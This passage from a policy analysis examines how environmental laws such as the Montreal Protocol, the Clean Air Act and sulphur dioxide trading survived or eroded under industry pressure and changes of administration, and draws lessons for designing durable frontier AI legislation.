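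Delegating power protects a policy only while the person who holds the power supports the policy. If that person reverses it, delegation can protect the reversal, because Congress must pass a new law to take the power back. The president can veto that law, and overriding the veto requires two-thirds of both chambers. In the 1970s Congress reserved the right to end a national emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional, and the emergency powers remained without that check.

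Some limits in the tariff laws restrained an unwilling president better than others. The 150-day limit in Section 122 took effect automatically, and supporters of that tariff would have needed a majority in Congress to extend it. Section 301 requires an investigation first, but the president appoints the US Trade Representative, who conducts it. In this case the requirement delayed the tariffs by a few months. If a frontier AI law let the president change its computing threshold, the president could raise it until the law covered no developer. A law that let the president lower the threshold but required a vote in Congress to raise it would be harder to undo in this way, though probably also harder to pass.

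## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer.

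The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but most other countries kept using them. In 1985 British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, they agreed to halve CFC production from its 1986 level by 1998 and to freeze production of halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

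Every member state of the United Nations has since joined. They have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

### How members tightened the treaty

The 1987 limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but the treaty required members to review them at least every four years. Expert panels report on the science, the effects of ozone loss, and the cost and availability of substitutes. Members can then deepen a cut or bring forward a deadline for any chemical already on the treaty's list, a step called an adjustment. Under the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, members must receive a proposal six months in advance and try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can adopt it as a last resort. An adjustment binds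 every member, and no legislature has to ratify it.

In 1995, for example, members used an adjustment to lower the cap on HCFCs, temporary substitutes that do less damage to ozone than CFCs. Adding a new chemical to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By 1998 members had adjusted and amended the treaty seven times, according to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. These frequent revisions protected the treaty from policy drift.

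The treaty also bans members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that have not joined. A country that sells 70 per cent of its refrigerator exports to members would risk losing those sales by staying out, and the risk would grow with each new member. The economist Barrett found that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough to make countries join.

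Developing countries received later deadlines and, from 1990, funding. They had contributed little to the problem, but their use of CFCs was growing quickly, and they could have wrecked the treaty by refusing to ratify it. Richer members therefore set up the Multilateral Fund to cover poorer members' compliance costs, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Members still renegotiate the fund every three years, and IISD, a research institute that covers environmental talks, reported that the next round was due in November 2026. The fund has been more reliable than the American aid for workers who lost their jobs to imports, partly because developing countries could withhold their cooperation until they received the money.

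### Why DuPont changed its position

In the mid-1970s DuPont, an American chemical company, had more than half of US capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but it lobbied against regulation and in 1980 helped found an industry group to oppose it. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes around then.

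DuPont first changed its position in September 1986, when it said in a statement that it would be "prudent to limit" worldwide emissions and that substitutes could be on sale in roughly five years if governments provided incentives. It meant a cap on growth, and it objected to deep cuts during the treaty negotiations. On 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions (the letter is quoted in *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace). On 15 March an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

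DuPont still did not support every faster timetable. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. In October 1991 it adopted 1996 as its own deadline, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

A common explanation is that DuPont expected to profit. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, point out that the spray-can ban had left American producers with too many factories, and that CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay more while CFCs were available, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. Buyers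 had little reason to resist, since a substitute at ten times the price would add only $9 to the cost of a $500 refrigerator containing $1 worth of CFCs.

In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) concluded from similar cases that rules tend to be stable when the regulated firms gain from them, as in Stigler's theory. Rules tend to be unstable when a few firms bear the costs, as in Olson's, unless the government compensates the losers. The ozone coalition thus fits the "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern, in which firms that profit from a rule, here DuPont, side with groups that support it on principle.

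Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), rejects the most popular version of this story, in which DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough on substitutes. He told Grist (2011) that DuPont had no substitute ready in 1986 or 1987 and had done no further research since about 1980. The important breakthroughs came from early 1988 onwards, he said, because companies feared the cuts that governments had already agreed. Parson traced the story of the secret breakthrough to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor. He apparently meant an article by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner.

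The 1997 article is harder to dismiss because it claims only that DuPont had made limited progress and trusted that it could outdo its rivals. DuPont was still gambling. In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the main substitutes were at least five years away and that one promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

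New scientific findings and the threat of stricter American law fit the timing of DuPont's decision to phase out CFCs better than expected profit does. DuPont opposed deep cuts in 1987 and rejected a phase-out less than three weeks before announcing one, which a company eager for a ban would be unlikely to do. Profit probably explains more about what happened next, when DuPont invested in substitutes and had much less reason to fight for CFCs.

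Divisions within industry then made stricter rules easier to pass. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) argues that the March 1988 report did not force any company to give up CFCs, and that DuPont's decision to do so broke up the business coalition against a phase-out. In April 1989 the German producer Hoechst set itself a 1995 deadline and urged its government to seek cuts across Europe. In June 1990 the protocol's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

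CFC producers had helped to create a process they could not fully control. Companies that used CFCs sometimes moved faster than those that made them. Electronics manufacturers found other ways to clean circuit boards, or stopped needing to clean them, and world use of the main CFC solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. As a result, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices and limited HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of the demand for CFCs.

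Barrett puts more weight on the treaty's design. He argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that treaties succeed when they change countries' incentives, and that most fail to do so. Some economists have countered that governments sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (2002) and concluded that the Montreal Protocol made a difference. Barrett accepts, though, that the starting conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, the substitutes were cheap compared with the damage, and the companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to make the substitutes.

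### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide, another gas that destroys ozone, to kill pests in soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. A ban raised their costs and gave them no new product to sell. Developed countries had to stop using the gas by 2005, except where a government could show that a use was critical and had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Governments had to apply for each exemption, an expert committee reviewed the application, and member countries voted on the amount allowed.

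The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) gives the amounts that members approved for developed countries.

| Year of use | All developed countries (tonnes) | United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 |
| 2016 | 270 | 235 |
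| 2017 | 35 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 |

The early exemptions for methyl bromide were generous. Applicants were supposed to show that existing stocks could not meet their needs, yet American companies held 9,974 tonnes in 2005, more than the US exemption for that year. The exempted amounts then fell almost every year, because each government had to justify its request again and the committee could recommend less as alternatives improved. Canada, the last country to apply, requested 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery in 2025, and no country applied in 2026.

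The treaty also exempts methyl bromide used to fumigate goods for quarantine or before shipment, and this exemption has no end date or yearly review. Companies still produced 8,935 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026). The panel considers several alternatives at least as effective for treatment before shipment, and suggests that members limit the exemption to quarantine. Emissions from the exempt uses are now similar to those that members eliminated by ending the critical-use exemptions. If a frontier AI law needs an exemption to pass, that exemption is more likely to shrink when developers must justify it again each year.

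### The return of CFC-11

Countries were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had risen by about 25 per cent, or 13,000 tonnes a year, since 2012. The pattern suggested new, unreported production in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap.

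In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and promised better monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had fallen roughly to their earlier level. Members did not have to punish China, but the problem had gone unreported for about six years.

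The monitoring network still has gaps. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite a later rise in emissions of HCFC-141b, another chemical used in foam, between 2017 and 2021. The expert panel also reports that 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year of methyl bromide emissions in China remain unexplained. In 2026 members discussed measures against illegal trade and pilot sites for more regional monitoring.

### Hydrofluorocarbons and American law

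Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, members amended the treaty in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent by the late 2040s. The Kigali Amendment gave the treaty a second purpose, limiting climate change, and members could reuse its existing panels, fund and adjustment procedure.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried in 2015 to restrict some HFCs under its existing power to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. A federal appeals court largely rejected the rule in 2017, JD Supra reported. Two foreign producers, Mexichem and Arkema, brought the case, while Chemours and Honeywell, which had invested in next-generation coolants, defended the rule.

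The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which Trump signed in December 2020, requires an 85 per cent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036. Chemours, Honeywell, air-conditioning manufacturers and environmental groups all lobbied for it. Its sponsors also accepted carve-outs for six uses, including inhalers, semiconductor manufacturing and military equipment, and barred states from restricting HFCs in those uses for at least five years. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers supported approval.

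These companies wanted rules that favoured their own chemicals. DuPont transferred its coolant business to Chemours in 2015. Two years later, according to The Intercept (2018), Chemours's chief executive met the head of the EPA to promote the company's coolants and hold off more environmentally friendly options.

Business support did not protect every part of the programme. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to relax a separate rule that limits which HFCs new equipment may contain. Supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses would have until 2032 to meet the strictest limits. Grocers welcomed the proposal, but the trade association for air-conditioning manufacturers objected that it would raise prices by keeping up demand for HFCs while the law reduced their supply. The proposal left the production cuts in place, which Congress had written into the Act.

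### How far the conditions hold for frontier AI

Studies of the Montreal Protocol usually attribute its success to the small number of producers, advances in science and the availability of substitutes. Epstein and colleagues agree, but think that these and other conditions worked in combination, and they warn against generalising from a single case.

Frontier AI also has few producers, mostly in the United States and China, because few companies can afford to train the most capable models. A regulator can therefore find them easily. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone with enough computing power can copy and modify the model, which was not possible with a CFC factory.

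The condition about substitutes mostly fails for frontier AI. People still needed refrigerators after the CFC ban, and the companies that had made CFCs could sell a more expensive coolant instead. Frontier AI rules usually add tests, reports and delays to the product a developer already sells. Some customers may pay extra for a model they trust, but developers have no separate, safer product that they could expect to sell at five times the price after a ban on the old one. They also have more to lose than the CFC makers did. CFCs brought in about 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's revenue, whereas frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

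Harm from frontier AI is much harder to measure than ozone loss. In 1987 research aircraft found chlorine compounds in the ozone hole, which tied the damage to CFCs. Some harms from AI, such as a cyberattack, can be counted after they happen, but no instrument measures the chance of a future catastrophe. Cheating would also be harder to detect. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 by sampling air in other countries, without needing permission from the factories that made it. A secret training run leaves no such trace, but it needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which governments could try to track.

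## The US Clean Air Act and its exemptions

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the main American law on air pollution from vehicles, power plants and factories. The House of Representatives passed it by 374 votes to 1 and the Senate by 73 to 0. Congress last made major changes to it in 1990, when the House approved the final text by 401 votes to 25 and the Senate by 89 to 10. The EPA estimates that combined American emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78 per cent between 1970 and 2020.

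The Act passed almost unanimously, in large part because of its timing. About 20 million people had taken part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and President Richard Nixon was competing with Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival at the next election, to back the tougher bill. Such a law would normally be an easy target for opponents, because the benefits of cleaner air are spread across the public while the costs fall on a few. The political scientist Charles Jones later argued that Congress had set goals nobody knew how to meet.

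### Features that protected the Act

The Act requires the EPA to limit common pollutants in outdoor air to levels that protect public health, with a margin of safety, and to review the limits every five years. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency may not consider cost when it sets them. Industry therefore cannot use cost, its best argument, at this stage, although states can consider it later when they decide how to meet the limits.

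These limits have been hard to weaken. In 2026 the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to cancel soot limits that the Biden administration had set two years earlier. The court refused on 26 June, according to *US court rejects EPA bid to ease regulations for coal-fired power plants* (Reuters, 2026). *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026) reports that the court also rejected a claim by industry groups and Republican-led states that the agency had lacked the power to issue the limits. The EPA can still write weaker limits, but it would have to justify them on health grounds.

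Congress also wrote deadlines into the Act, requiring carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 90 per cent by 1975. The EPA and Congress postponed the deadlines several times, and carmakers met most of the original targets only in the early 1980s. Still, the companies had to ask publicly for each delay, and the targets stayed in place.

States write their own plans for meeting the air quality limits. If a plan is inadequate, the EPA can impose its own, and the state can lose federal highway money. Since 1990 large polluters have paid fees that fund the state permit offices, which partly protects those offices from federal budget cuts.

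The Act was the first federal environmental law to let citizens sue polluters for breaking it or the EPA for neglecting a duty. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used this right in the 1970s to force the agency to regulate lead in the air. Citizen suits ease the organising problem that Olson described, because one group with a few lawyers can act for millions of people. But lawsuits are slow. Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules* reports that two groups are still in court over incinerator standards they say the agency has refused to set for 25 years.

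California began regulating car exhaust before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own vehicle standards, but let California apply for a waiver, which the EPA must grant unless it has one of a few narrow grounds for refusal. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to copy California's standards. As a result, carmakers that had wanted a single national rule faced two sets of standards. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, reports that administrations of both parties have granted more than 75 waivers. The waivers let supporters of stricter rules make progress in California when Congress would not act. Opponents of state AI laws want federal preemption to prevent the same thing from happening with AI.

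### Old power plants and new source review

The Act required new power plants to meet national emission standards but left existing ones for the states to regulate, an exemption known as grandfathering. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, in *Struggling for Air* (2016), call this the Act's tragic flaw. Legislators expected the old plants to wear out and close within a few decades, but the exemption made them more valuable because any replacement would need expensive pollution controls.

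Suppose an old plant emits 10,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and its owner is about to replace it with one that would emit 8,000. A rule then limits new plants to 1,000 tonnes.

| Policy | Emissions over 30 years (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| No rule, old plant replaced at once | 240,000 |
| Rule for new plants, old plant replaced at once | 30,000 |
| Rule for new plants, old plant kept for another 10 years | 120,000 |

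The delay wastes much of the rule's benefit, but the rule still halves emissions. The rule would do more harm than good only if the owner kept the old plant for more than 23 extra years.

States did little to make up for the exemption. Many let plants meet local limits by building taller chimneys, which carried the pollution into other states. Revesz found that the country had two chimneys taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

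In 1977 Congress tried to end the exemption gradually through a permit programme called new source review. An owner whose changes to an old plant significantly increased its emissions would have to install modern controls. But the EPA's regulations exempted "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement" without defining it clearly. Owners rebuilt old plants part by part and described the work as routine.

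Congress also made new plants more expensive in 1977 by requiring them to remove a share of their sulphur emissions even if they burned low-sulphur coal. This gave owners one more reason to keep old plants running. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, traces the rule to an alliance between environmental groups and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who feared losing customers to western mines with cleaner coal. The alliance is a clear case of bootleggers and Baptists.

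Enforcement of new source review changed with each administration. In 1999 the Clinton administration sued seven electricity companies over decades of unpermitted work. One defendant, American Electric Power, agreed in 2007 to install pollution controls worth about $4.6 billion. In 2003 the Bush administration proposed a rule that would treat a replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20 per cent of the unit's value, but the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in 2006. In 2017 the EPA told owners it would not second-guess their forecasts of how a project would affect emissions.

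The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2012 that generating units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45 per cent of fossil-fuel electricity in 2010 but emitted 75 per cent of the sector's sulphur dioxide. They emitted 3.6 times as much per unit of electricity as newer units. Older plants would have been dirtier anyway, so the comparison does not measure the effect of grandfathering.

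In a 1993 study of 44 electricity companies, Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue estimated that stricter rules for new plants had raised the average age of the companies' equipment by about three years, or a quarter, but they found no significant effect on total emissions. Later work suggests that new source review also discouraged improvements to existing plants. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone found in 2004 that it reduced the rate of plant modifications in New York State, with little sign that it sped up closures. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that the threat of enforcement led owners of vulnerable coal plants to invest less in them, without a detectable change in emissions.

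The evidence that grandfathering kept old equipment in use is stronger than the evidence that it raised total pollution. Grandfathering outlived its purpose, and the attempt to phase it out failed because companies controlled the facts that determined whether a change to a plant counted as a "modification". A frontier AI law that exempted models already on the market would face a similar problem. Models go out of date much faster than power plants, but a developer could keep retraining an exempt model and call each new version an update.

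### Trading in sulphur dioxide

Sulphur dioxide from coal plants causes acid rain and forms fine particles that damage lungs and hearts. Legislators from coal and car-making districts blocked new controls throughout the 1980s. The 1990 amendments ended the deadlock by introducing tradable permits, called allowances. From 1995 the 263 dirtiest large generating units needed one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and from 2000 almost all fossil-fuel plants did. The permanent cap was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

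Congress gave nearly all the allowances to existing plants for free. From 2000, the basic formula gave each generating unit allowances for 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel it had burned annually in the mid-1980s. A generating unit that had burned 40 trillion Btu a year would get 24,000 allowances. If it emitted 60,000 tons, its owner could cut emissions, buy 36,000 more allowances or do some of each. Midwestern states that depended on high-sulphur coal won extra allowances, but Senator Robert Byrd's proposal to compensate coal miners who lost their jobs failed in the Senate by one vote. Congress settled for a smaller retraining programme.

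Like the 1970 exemption, the free allowances favoured old plants. But an owner who cut emissions could sell the spare allowances, so each ton emitted had a price even at a plant that had received its allowances for free.

Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reviewed the programme in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013). Sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, while electricity generation from coal plants rose by 25 per cent. Estimated cost savings over conventional regulation range from 15 to 90 per cent. Some of the reduction in emissions was due to railway deregulation, which had made low-sulphur western coal cheaper to ship. Most of the benefit came from fewer deaths caused by fine particles, which Congress had barely considered in 1990.

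That discovery led indirectly to the collapse of the market. The health evidence justified a much lower cap, but Congress had fixed the cap in the statute, and President George W. Bush's bill to lower it stalled in the Senate in 2005. The EPA tried to get the same result by regulation, requiring plants in eastern states to surrender two or more allowances per ton. Allowance prices rose to about $1,600 in anticipation. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency could not rewrite the 1990 programme by regulation. North Carolina, which wanted firmer protection from its neighbours' pollution, had brought the case alongside power companies that held allowances. In 2011 the EPA issued a replacement rule with separate limits for each state, and plants could not use the old allowances to meet it. Allowances sold for less than a dollar each at the agency's 2012 auction.

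*Reforms at Risk*, which Patashnik published in 2008, the year of the court ruling, presented sulphur dioxide trading as a reform that lasted because companies had invested in it and built their plans around the market. He was right that the companies would not try to bring back the old system, and emissions kept falling, but the companies' investments did not save the market. Some companies joined the lawsuit to protect the value of their allowances, which ended up almost worthless. They had no claim to compensation because Congress had written into the law that an allowance is not a property right.

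The case also changes what policy drift implies. Congress protected the cap from agencies by writing the number into the statute, but this also meant that nobody could update it when the science changed. Further cuts in pollution came through other parts of the Act, which made no provision for the old allowances.

### What Congress reversed in 2025

Between 2023 and 2025 the EPA granted three waivers for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035 and its tighter standards for lorries. The Trump administration sent the waivers to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law lets the Senate cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, and bars the agency from issuing a similar rule later. The Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office had both concluded that a waiver is not a rule, but Congress cancelled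 all three waivers in May 2025. In the House, 35 Democrats voted to cancel the car waiver.

Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief. Six years earlier, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW had agreed with California on standards somewhat stricter than Trump's, so the industry's support for the state had depended on how much the next rules would cost. Eleven states sued over the cancellation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States* lists those who asked to join the federal government's side: carmakers, dealers, oil refiners, convenience stores and corn growers, whose crop is made into ethanol for petrol. A trade association for electric vehicles asked to join the states.

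The government answered, "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law" (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Defends Move to Deny California’s Vehicle Emissions Waivers*, 2025). At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" (Atkins, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*, 2026). The case was still pending in November.

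The administration then tried the same manoeuvre on older waivers, but this time it lost in court before Congress voted. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including one from 2009, and in July it sent another two. On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to withdraw the first four while the case continued. For decades the EPA had said in its waiver decisions that waivers were not rules. The law professor Ann Carlson points out that judges may be less willing to overturn a decision Congress has already made than one made by an agency (*Judge Smacks Down EPA’s Attempt to Revoke Six of California’s Waivers*, Legal Planet). The administration appealed on 15 September (Shepardson (2026), *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). In November senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to reverse Howell's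 ruling, but by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure (Shepardson (2026), *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

Another federal lawsuit seeks to use a separate fuel economy law to block California's carbon dioxide standards and electric vehicle requirements (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026).

### What the EPA repealed

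In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act. Two years later the EPA found that they endanger public health and welfare, and this "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for its climate rules. The agency repealed the finding in February 2026, along with all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the agency argued that the Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, that American vehicles emit too little to matter, and that regulating them is costly and futile.

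Health and environmental groups, electric vehicle companies and 24 states challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit. Carmakers asked the court not to restore the standards, warning that they might have to restrict sales of petrol cars to comply (Guillén, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*, 2026). By mid-August the court had not scheduled arguments on the substance of the case, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

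Many of the challengers seem to be in no hurry. In July they asked for a 30-day pause so that the EPA could redo an analysis it had changed after public comment closed. Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects that their real aim is to leave the case undecided until a new president can reverse the policy (Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). That strategy would make sense because, if the courts accept the EPA's reading of the Act, no later administration could use the Act to regulate greenhouse gases unless Congress changed the law.

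In September the EPA also repealed Biden's carbon limits for power plants and suggested that it should not regulate the sector's greenhouse gases at all, according to Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*. This position is awkward for oil companies, which, like the Justice Department, have asked the Supreme Court to stop a lawsuit in which Boulder, Colorado, seeks damages for climate change. They argue that Congress gave the job of regulating these emissions to the EPA, not state courts. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, quotes lawyers who think the repeals weaken that argument. Although federal climate rules had cost the industry money, they had also given it a legal defence against states and cities.

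### Exemptions and non-enforcement

Section 112 of the Act, which covers toxic pollutants such as mercury, lets the president exempt a plant for up to two years at a time. The president must determine that the technology needed to comply is not available and that the exemption serves national security. No president had used the power before 2025. In March of that year, the EPA invited companies to apply. By December, Trump had exempted 188 coal plants, chemical plants and other facilities, more than a third of those eligible, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Clean Air Act Exemptions Increase Toxic Air Pollution for Millions* (2025). He exempted more chemical plants in July 2026.

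The exemption for coal plants runs from July 2027 to July 2029, and the older mercury limits still apply in the meantime. Records in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump Administration Handed Out Sweeping Free Passes to Pollute* (2026) show that some operators had not asked for an exemption or had said they could comply. That is hard to reconcile with a finding that the technology does not exist.

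No court seems to have ruled on whether the exemptions are lawful. A judge paused the coal plant case in September 2025, and a March 2026 filing requested, with consent, a further pause (NRDC's *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al*). In the chemical plant case, which has gone further, the government argues that the Act bars courts from reviewing the president's decision and that a court may not order relief against a president anyway (*Government Response Plaintiff Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

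Non-enforcement is even harder to challenge, because courts rarely review an agency's decision not to prosecute. In March 2025 the EPA told its staff that enforcement should not shut down any stage of energy production unless there was an imminent threat to health or the law expressly required it. Citizen suits were meant for this situation. They let neighbours sue the owner of a plant that breaks its limits, but not if the president has exempted the plant, because the owner is then no longer breaking the law.

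## The US climate bill of 2009 and the clean energy subsidies of 2022

Many American environmental groups concluded from the market in sulphur dioxide allowances that Congress could limit carbon dioxide in the same way, with a cap and tradable permits. Sponsors of two major climate bills have since tried to win allies by offering them financial benefits. The 2009 bill would have given companies free permits, but it died in the Senate. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 became law and provided tax credits, many of which Congress ended or shortened less than three years later.

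### Free permits and the House vote

In January 2007 a group of large companies and environmental organisations launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to design a national carbon market and lobby Congress to adopt it. Bartosiewicz and Miley, two journalists who reconstructed the campaign, count 32 members by the end of 2008. The members included Duke Energy, BP, ConocoPhillips, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They published a detailed plan in January 2009, and Representatives Henry Waxman and Ed Markey based their climate bill on it, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010).

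In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) explains that the environmental groups wanted corporate partners because they assumed business leaders could bring Republican votes. The bill needed some of those votes because Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to vote against a carbon cap. The assumption looked reasonable at the time, since six Republican senators had voted for a carbon market in 2003, and John McCain, the party's 2008 presidential candidate, had sponsored that bill.

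Waxman and Markey used the permits to gather votes. Their aides said the government would give away 85 per cent of them when the programme began in 2012 and auction the rest, according to Scientific American's *How Should the U.S. Apportion the Right to Pollute?* The electricity industry would receive 35 per cent, most of which would go to local distributors, which had to use it to protect customers from price rises. Analysts valued all the permits for 2016, when the cap would be 5.3 billion tons, at $80 billion to $108 billion (Scientific American's *Why the Right to Emit Carbon Dioxide Is Given Away*). The electricity industry's share would therefore have been worth at least $28 billion that year.

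The sponsors could win support by giving permits away without allowing more pollution, because free permits did not raise the cap. But the government could not sell those permits, which left less money for the public. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that households would get about 31 per cent of the permits' value in 2020, through direct payments and lower utility bills, according to CBPP's *Senate Can Strengthen Climate Legislation by Reducing Corporate Welfare*.

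The House passed the bill 219 to 212 on 26 June 2009. Roll Call's *House Narrowly Passes Landmark Climate Bill* (2009) credits its passage to deals with Rick Boucher, a Democrat from a coal district in Virginia, and Collin Peterson, who bargained for farm interests. Even so, 44 Democrats voted against it, many from farming and coal-burning states in the South and Midwest, and eight Republicans voted for it (Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (2009)). If those eight had voted no, the bill would have failed 211 to 220.

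In the Senate, opponents could block the bill unless 60 of the 100 members voted to end debate. On 16 February 2010, while senators were still seeking a compromise, BP, ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar left USCAP. ConocoPhillips (2010) said it wanted fairer treatment for transport fuels and a larger role for natural gas. A BP spokesman complained that concessions to the coal industry would keep demand for gas flat or reduce it, according to AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010). The concessions that won votes from coal districts had helped to drive away gas producers. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gave up on the bill in July 2010, when no Republican senator would support any version of it.

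### Skocpol's explanation and the replies

Skocpol blames the 2009 bill's failure largely on a strategy designed for insiders. Companies and environmental groups negotiated the details in private, while separate advertising campaigns promoted climate action to the public in general terms. In a Rasmussen poll in May 2009, only 24 per cent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents told families that the bill would cost each of them up to $3,100 a year. Supporters could not easily answer with a benefit of similar size, because most of the bargaining had been over what industries would receive.

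The alliance also constrained companies less than environmental groups. A company could help shape the bill in USCAP while paying a trade association to fight the resulting bill. Environmental groups could not campaign for a tougher bill without collapsing the talks. They also wanted a law more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions on free permits and on offsets, which let a polluter pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Like the companies in USCAP, an AI developer could endorse a safety bill while its trade association lobbied against it.

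Skocpol compares this campaign with the one for the Affordable Care Act. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, raised $47 million and began organising across dozens of states in 2008. Its members wanted the law to include a public insurance plan. When they lost that fight, they kept pressing wavering Democrats to pass the rest. Climate campaigners had more money. One group founded by former vice president Al Gore spent $80 million to $100 million a year. But the campaigners spent most of their money on advertising, and their main field campaign for the bill started only after the House vote. When the Senate talks broke down, they had no comparable network to demand another attempt.

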